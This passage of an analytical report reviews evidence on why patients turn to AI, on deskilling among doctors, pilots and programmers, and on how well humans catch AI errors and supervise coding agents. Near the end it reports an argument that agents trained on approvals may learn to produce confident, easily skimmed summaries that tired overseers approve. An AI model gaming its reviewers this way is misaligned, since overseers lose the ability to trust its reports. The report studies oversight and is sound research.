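The researchers could randomly assign the source of the advice but not people's scepticism. They define medical scepticism as distrust of medical institutions combined with confidence in managing one's own health, and either could make an AI more appealing. Earlier research also links scepticism to having no insurance and no regular doctor. A sceptic may therefore favour AI because they have had bad experiences with doctors, generally prefer to decide alone, or have no doctor available. Only the first and last reasons involve unreliable providers.

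### From reasons to causes

People who give a reason for using AI might have used it even without that reason. For example, a patient who ticks "felt dismissed" may also have ticked "curious" and "wanted answers quickly". The surveys also put these questions only to users. If 21% of users and 21% of non-users had felt dismissed by a provider, feeling dismissed would not predict who turns to AI.

Groups with poorer access to care do not consistently use AI more for health. In the KFF poll, uninsured Americans used AI for mental health advice more often than insured ones (30% against 14%), but not for physical health advice. Lower-income adults are more likely to cite cost as a reason for using AI, yet Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 28% of them used chatbots for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Poor access could still push people towards AI, but the effect could be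 hidden because richer and more educated people use chatbots more for everything. Age also complicates the insurance comparison, since young adults are more likely to be uninsured and to use AI.

*Where Can Artificial Intelligence Assist Cancer Care?* found that Chinese cancer patients who had waited longer, or who were less satisfied, were more inclined to use AI. But in the Chinese hospital experiment, access to a chatbot lowered patients' satisfaction with their doctors. Some AI users may therefore have become dissatisfied only after they could compare their doctor with the AI.

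A King's College London survey included a small experiment on human unreliability. Half the sample compared an AI with "a doctor", and the other half compared it with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". For predicting who is at risk of a stroke, the share who trusted the doctor more fell from 58% to 45% when the doctor was described as being at the end of a shift, while the share who trusted the AI more rose from 13% to 18%. For psychological therapy, the doctor's share fell from 78% to 55%, and the AI's rose from 5% to 12%. Most of the trust the doctor lost did not go to the AI. The question was about trust, so the results don't show whom people would choose to consult.

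A hypothetical choice would at least separate what people prefer from what is available to them. Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, registered an experiment in which 2,400 people choose between an AI consultation and a doctor as the price, the wait and the AI's abilities vary. The experiment also varies whether the doctor is new or the patient's usual one, which could help show how much people value a trusted relationship.

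A natural experiment would show what people actually do. In a natural experiment, something outside people's control changes conditions for some of them but not for similar people. Suppose a town's only medical practice closes because its owner dies. Researchers could compare the change in chatbot use there with the change in similar towns whose practices stayed open. If use rose from 20% to 32% in the town that lost its practice and from 20% to 27% in the others, the closure would account for about 5 points of the increase and the general spread of AI for the other 7. This estimate is valid only if use would otherwise have grown by the same amount in the town that lost its practice as in the others.

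No published study appears to have done this for waiting times. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that researchers still know "next to nothing" about patients who use general chatbots for their own care. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) suggests that the end of enhanced subsidies under the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, could lead more uninsured people to rely on chatbots. Researchers could test this by comparing people who lost subsidies with similar people insured through an employer, but the effect of losing affordable cover may differ from that of a long wait.

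A study of a new clinic would be more useful than one of a closure, because it would also test whether people return to doctors. If waits fell but chatbot use didn't, people who had turned to AI for lack of a doctor would have stayed with it for some other reason, such as habit or privacy.

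## Whether people lose skills when AI does their work

Few researchers have tested the third premise, that delegation reduces skill, by taking AI away from working professionals and seeing how they perform. In medicine, nearly all the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and most of the evidence from other fields comes from students and programmers learning something new.

### What a drop in unaided performance can mean

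Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ for what the same person can do without it after a period of use. The change in skill is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

ΔK is negative when people lose skills they had (deskilling), but it can be positive when AI keeps them from learning as much as they otherwise would (never-skilling). For example, a trainee whose test score rises from 20% to 50% has learned something, but if similar trainees without AI reach 65%, using AI may have lowered her final score by 15 points. Tests of deskilling also need a comparison group, because skills change with experience and workload.

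People can also do worse without AI even when they haven't lost any skill. A doctor who usually has AI to help may look less carefully when it is off. This differs from automation bias, which happens while the system is on. A reminder could restore her effort at once, without the practice it takes to rebuild a lost skill.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

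*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

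Before the doctors had the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

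The fall was very uneven. The figures for the second period in this table follow from the totals that the paper gives for each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with it off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

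Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, which could be chance. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could also be chance. No theory of deskilling predicts such a difference between women and men, so a few people with unusually high rates in the first period may account for much of the result. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates at the highest-scoring centres may have fallen partly through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but not why the average fell, unless rates in the first period were high overall by chance. Rates fell for most of the doctors and rose for only four.

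The doctors found about as many of the most dangerous growths in both periods. They detected 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in the first period and 0.063 in the second, and found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. These counts are too small to rule out a difference.

### What else changed that winter

Healthcare in Europe (2025) reported that a comment published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and two of his co-authors have been more cautious, describing the work as "hypothesis-generating" in reply to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title.

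The researchers have good reason for caution, because more than the use of AI changed during the study. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

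The patients also changed: more of those in the second period were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the patients' median age was lower (59 against 62). Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The statistical adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from the rest, so it would have missed a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for 37% of patients.

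The results with the AI switched on are the most puzzling. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. The same gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28% to about 34%. With the AI on, they reached only 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than their rate before they had it, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. But if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen even if the doctors' skills had not changed.

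Another objection is that the decline may not matter, because AI improves detection when it is on. Across about 17,600 colonoscopies in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those done with AI and 27.3% of those done without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study presented at a conference in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. That study compared different periods, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

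Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the AI is on. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found a gain of 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised detection from 28.4% to 36.5% when it was on, and the same doctors dropped to 22.4% when it was off, patients as a whole would be better off if the AI was on in more than about 43% of procedures. With the Polish figures, they would be worse off however often it was on. The trials may also exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in their comparison groups often used AI on other days and might have declined in the same way.

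### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study appeared in June 2026, and Yuichi Mori was an author of both. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

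| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three declined and three improved. But the study doesn't exclude a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

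By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, and after adjustment they were no better without AI than at the start. Without a comparison group of trainees who never had AI, the study cannot show whether these doctors had reached their normal level before it began or learned less than they otherwise would have.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did.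 Their detection rate without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors and that those who started with high rates kept improving in procedures without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The Japanese patients may also not have been comparable, even though the team matched them statistically. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East*, published by Okumura's group in February 2026, attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. It also concedes that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to settle the matter.

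### Practice, attention and habit

The Polish doctors still had plenty of practice. In the second period they did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI, about four-fifths of the earlier number. It would be surprising if that small reduction, over three months, eroded a skill that took decades to build. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, nevertheless cites the study as an example of regression through disuse.

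A change in attention fits better. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when making decisions without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argue that doctors using AI wait for its markings and stop searching systematically.

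If so, the doctors may have kept their new way of looking on days without AI. Such a habit would fall somewhere between low effort and lost skill, because they could still search properly but would no longer do so by default. The Norwegian result is compatible with a habit that fades once the AI is gone. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could warn a random half of the doctors before an AI-free day that their detection rates had slipped. If the warned doctors recovered at once, that would show they still had the skill.

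The cause makes no difference to a patient examined on one of those days, but it matters for the five-step argument, which depends on people slowly losing ability until nobody can step in. Doctors who recover within a day of a warning could still step in.

### Skills after years of automation

Studies of older automation cover much longer periods. The best known is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), in which Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures.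 Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The researchers had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each one had lost. Other evidence on hand-flying is less reassuring. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study as showing that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Still, the experiment suggests that some of the skills in a job can decay while others survive. A check flight that tested only handling would have missed the pilots' main weakness.

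Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a reprint of a June 2026 *Nature* news report, describes an even clearer case of forgetting. In a 2018 study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which is deskilling in the strict sense. The software was not AI, but the accountants had gone without practice for far longer than the Polish doctors.

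### Programmers who never learned the library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning a new skill. The 52 participants programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

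The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a large difference (Cohen's d = 0.74). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had more errors to fix (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI).

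Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
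| asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. The groups were tiny, however, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, or better at programming, than those who pasted in answers. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

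This is never-skilling on a very small scale. Nobody in the experiment became worse at anything, so the *Nature* report's subtitle is wrong to say that AI tools degrade the abilities of software engineers. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up the next time they needed Trio.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to AI but points out that they may do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn as much overall by doing a third more tasks. In the experiment, however, if quiz scores are a rough measure of learning, the four people who delegated everything learned 58% as much as the group without AI. They would have needed to do about 70% more tasks to keep up, but they were only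 about 18% faster. Newer coding agents may be fast enough to close that gap, but they also leave the programmer fewer errors to struggle with, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using them.

### Does the gap last, and does everyone have it?

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested programming students twice. Immediately after the work, 85% of the 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the 29 who had AI. At the second test, 4% of the students without AI and 41% of those with it could not recall any line. Students who forget a line of code may still be able to write one, but those without AI also scored higher on the retention quiz as a whole both times.

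Results are harder to interpret when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the researchers also modelled each person's starting ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Ordinary users whose practice looked more dependent on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for elite contests.

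Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, one of those Fan collects, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic conversation while an AI coached them and improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

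By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI performed worse without it, across trials with 1,222 people (d of about −0.42). The effect appeared mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui found that students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. Most of these results, along with a school trial by Bastani and colleagues that compared two designs of AI tutor, suggest that people learn less when the AI does the thinking for them. Fan calls this a strong candidate rather than an established fact, because no experiment has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do. Fan also holds that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population.

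### What reviewers of medicine could find

Concern about deskilling in medicine is much older than the evidence for it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) separates deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", which is close to never-skilling. The systematic part of the review identified 17 distinct concerns in 22 sources, covering physical examination, diagnosis, clinical judgement and communication with patients. Six of the sources were interview studies about what people think of AI, and the rest were mostly reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The review is therefore useful for learning what doctors fear and where researchers should look, but it provides little evidence of how much skill anyone has lost.

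The journal accepted that review about a week before the Polish study appeared. A later review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence on skill retention and found only the Polish study. The *Nature* report describes the early results as "not good" in its headline and leads with the Polish study and Shen and Tamkin's. It also cites a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. It doesn't mention the Japanese study or the Norwegian one, which came out two weeks before the report. With those two studies included, the early results in medicine are mixed.

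### Did frustration with people start any of this?

None of these studies links a loss of skill to delegation that began with frustration at a human provider. Whether the AI was on depended on the date in Poland, the room in Japan, and the researchers' decision in Norway. Shen and Tamkin assigned AI at random. The puzzle solvers and the Codeforces users chose to use it, but not because a person had let them down.

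The link between unreliable human help and skill loss would be most direct for learners. A junior programmer who gives up on a dismissive senior colleague and asks an AI instead is let down and may also fail to learn. Shen and Tamkin note that they did not compare AI help with human help. Their control group had neither and learned more than the AI group, which suggests that the junior might do better to struggle alone for a while, though a good mentor might be better still.

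### Skills that nobody needs any more

The best reply to this evidence is that some skills deserve to disappear. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes. Satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction, and most seem content with the exchange. Van de Sande and colleagues apply the argument to colonoscopy. A doctor who can trust AI to check each frame of video may focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with the effects of calculators and autopilots. On this view, testing how well a doctor finds growths without AI measures a skill she was right to give up, but not the skills she gained.

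The reply is correct for many skills. Few programmers need to remember the exact wording of a command that they can look up in seconds. But hospitals and software companies rely on people to notice when AI is wrong, while nobody relies on archers to notice when a gun misfires. The autopilot is also a poor example, since pilots still have to take over from it. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is missing or misleading.

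People can therefore safely lose a skill only if they don't need it to check the AI or to replace it. Shen and Tamkin say that to check AI-written code, people still need to be able to find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it. They think remembering syntax will matter less. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells coding assistants, likewise says people will need the skills to catch errors and guide what AI produces.

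In colonoscopy, the AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor has to expose the whole lining. She also has to dismiss false alarms and recognise growths the AI doesn't mark. In the study of about 17,600 procedures, AI made no significant difference to the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to miss. In a cockpit, the equivalent skills are knowing where the aircraft is and noticing that an instrument has failed. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Communications of the ACM, adds skills that aren't specific to any job, such as verifying a calculation and analysing information.

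Some of these are the skills that people kept or learned least well. The pilots in Casner's study could still fly by hand but had trouble recognising failed instruments, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's fell furthest behind at finding errors. Two small studies cannot establish a rule, but these don't support the hope that only obsolete skills will fade.

Taking over from an AI requires more skills than checking its work. If the AI goes down, a programmer has to remember the syntax, a pilot has to fly steadily by hand, and a doctor has to find growths at a good rate without the AI marking them on the screen. A hospital can let its doctors lose more of their skills if it expects them only to check the AI than if it expects them to carry on without it.

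## How well people catch AI errors and take over when AI fails

In the hypothetical part of the Care Connect example, a software update makes the AI underestimate the urgency of a certain kind of chest pain. To correct one of these errors, a doctor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to overrule the AI, and then treat the patient without its help.

Noticing an error takes attention and a sense of what a normal case looks like. Diagnosing the problem takes medical knowledge and some idea of how the AI goes wrong, because one chest pain case rated too low could be an isolated mistake or the first sign of hundreds like it. The doctor needs well-founded confidence in her own judgement, as well as time and authority, to overrule a system that is usually right. Treating the patient is the only step that takes the full skill of the job.

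Doctors can fail to stop many of the AI's errors even when they do fairly well at each step, because a failure at any step can let an error through. If they notice 80% of the errors, correctly diagnose 90% of those cases and overrule the AI in 90% of the cases they have correctly diagnosed, they stop about 65% of the errors (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for expecting people to do badly at this comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, who wrote mainly about industrial plants. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

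1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave people to monitor the system and take over in abnormal conditions.
2. Abnormal conditions demand more skill than routine ones, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.
3. People keep their skills and knowledge only by using them.
4. Automation removes the routine work in which they would have used them.
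5. Operators are therefore least prepared when they are most needed.

The third premise covers knowledge of the system's current state as well as dexterity. Someone who runs a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its state, and manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form one. A person who suddenly takes over from an automatic system lacks both this picture and recent practice. A doctor who has read AI summaries all day is in a similar position, though she can usually question the patient, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act.

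Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay alert to rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also have to judge a system that their company installed because it does the job better than they do.

A hypothetical example shows why that is hard. An AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor is right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the doctor is right in 8.5 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, but wrong in 13.5 of the 90 cases it gets right. So when the two disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the AI. The doctor can improve on the AI only if she can tell in which disagreements she is right.

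The argument is weakest on how quickly the third premise takes effect. The colonoscopy studies have mixed results on whether experienced doctors' skills decline at all, and the airline pilots kept their manual skills better than their ability to recognise failed instruments. Bainbridge also noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the danger is greatest with systems that rarely fail. She suggested that these systems may need the most spending on training. She added that the first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators, whose skills later generations won't have. Tests on today's experienced professionals may therefore overestimate how well their successors will perform.

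*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test the early steps by giving people bad advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one was. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

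| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The accuracy of the least and most experienced readers differed by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestion was right and by nearly 26 when it was wrong. Correct suggestions hid most of the difference in skill, so a hospital that checked results only when the system was working might think its trainees were as good as its senior staff. The larger gap is the best evidence here that skill helps people catch errors, though experienced radiologists may differ from trainees in other ways too. Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than anyone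 would accept in a real product, and the experiment had no real patients.

Doctors who diagnosed written cases also did worse after bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

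Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If that group got 90.5% of its unaltered cases right, it still got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right.

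The trial compared bad advice with good advice but had no group without advice, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

These experiments measured automation bias. The researchers varied the advice but not how long people had relied on AI, so the results can't show that reliance made anyone worse at catching errors.

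### Overseers who caught the errors

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide a counter-example from real work. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016 their screens showed a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss some of the highest-scoring cases. A fault in the system made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to overrule it.

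The workers need not have realised that anything was broken. They had the details of the call and the county's records, and anyone who judged from those would disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one. This kind of oversight works even if overseers don't detect a fault, as long as they have their own information and use it. But the test was fairly easy, since most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. The radiologists also had independent information, the mammogram, and it did not protect them nearly as well.

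*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. The researchers analysed doctors' notes for signs of copying from the AI, and could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, and the trial did not test what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

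### How a falling catch rate can stay hidden

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and makes errors in 2% of them. A reviewer catches 80% of the 200 errors, so 40 get through. Later the AI improves and makes only 100 errors, but the reviewer, now less practised or less attentive, catches only 60% of them, so 40 still get through. Then a faulty update raises the AI's error rate to 10%.

| Situation | AI errors | Caught | Get through |
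|---|---|---|---|
| original AI, 80% caught | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| better AI, 60% caught | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| faulty update, 60% caught | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| faulty update, 80% caught | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The organisation's records would not show the decline, because they include the 60 corrections but not the errors the reviewer missed. A manager who assumed that the catch rate was still 80% would infer that the AI had made 75 errors and that 15 had got through, when in fact 40 had. The reviewer's lower catch rate becomes a serious problem only after the update, when she misses 200 more errors than she would have at the old rate. A sudden rush of mistakes might make her more alert, but it might also leave her less time for each case.

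Checking less as an AI improves can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on drafts of company accounts. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, so a full check saves time only when the error rate is above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer, a Claude model, checked more when the researchers told it that the error rate was higher. The experiment involved no people, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A human reviewer who checks less may be using her time well if she knows the current error rate, but she probably won't know it after a faulty update.

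Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If the reviewer in the example wrongly changes 1% of the AI's correct outputs, she removes 160 errors and adds 98 with the original AI. With the better AI she removes 60 and adds 99, so patients would be safer without her. Even at her old catch rate, she would remove only 80. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues more generally that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. If that is right, the reason to keep a reviewer is to guard against the faulty update, where she would remove 600 errors and add 90.

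### Experienced users of a coding agent

Some of the largest datasets on how supervision changes with experience come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI agents, which can, for example, run code. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve each action by default before the agent takes it. They can turn on full auto-approve instead, and they can interrupt the agent while it is working.

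Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic argues that experienced users auto-approve more because they have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The rise in auto-approval on its own looks like complacency, but these users also interrupt more, which they would have no reason to do if they had stopped watching altogether.

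But the rise in interruptions may not mean that users are more vigilant. Users who approve each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once they turn on auto-approve, they mainly have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

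Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. They may be rubber-stamping, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

People seem less involved in harder work, which is worrying because mistakes in complex work are likely to be harder to spot afterwards. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' individual actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The difference is partly due to long tasks, where approving every step becomes impractical.

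Neither measure shows how many errors each group missed. To find out, researchers could plant the same harmless mistakes in the sessions of new and experienced users. Better-targeted supervision is plausible for software, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower or different in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. This is often the case in medicine. Anthropic also sells the agent and uses these findings to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action.

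### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are much more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's user is also its supervisor, but the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them. Users face one approval request after another and stop paying close attention. To keep up, they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the skills they would need to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success in training, the next agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

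The slogan conflates inattention, which a break may cure, with loss of skill, which happens when people stop doing the work themselves. Someone who reviewed AI output in the morning and did the same work by hand in the afternoon might become inattentive without losing any skill, so it would be misleading to say that oversight had degraded her skill.

The evidence is also stronger for the claim about attention than for the claim about lasting decline. For attention, Mitchell and colleagues draw on developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged and on a long record of automation research, which make the claim credible. But their paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its evidence for lasting decline is quite remote from oversight, such as a study that measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would count how many planted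 errors the same overseers caught in their first month and their twelfth, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work by hand. Without such a test, it is also possible that overseers get better with experience because they learn how a particular system fails.

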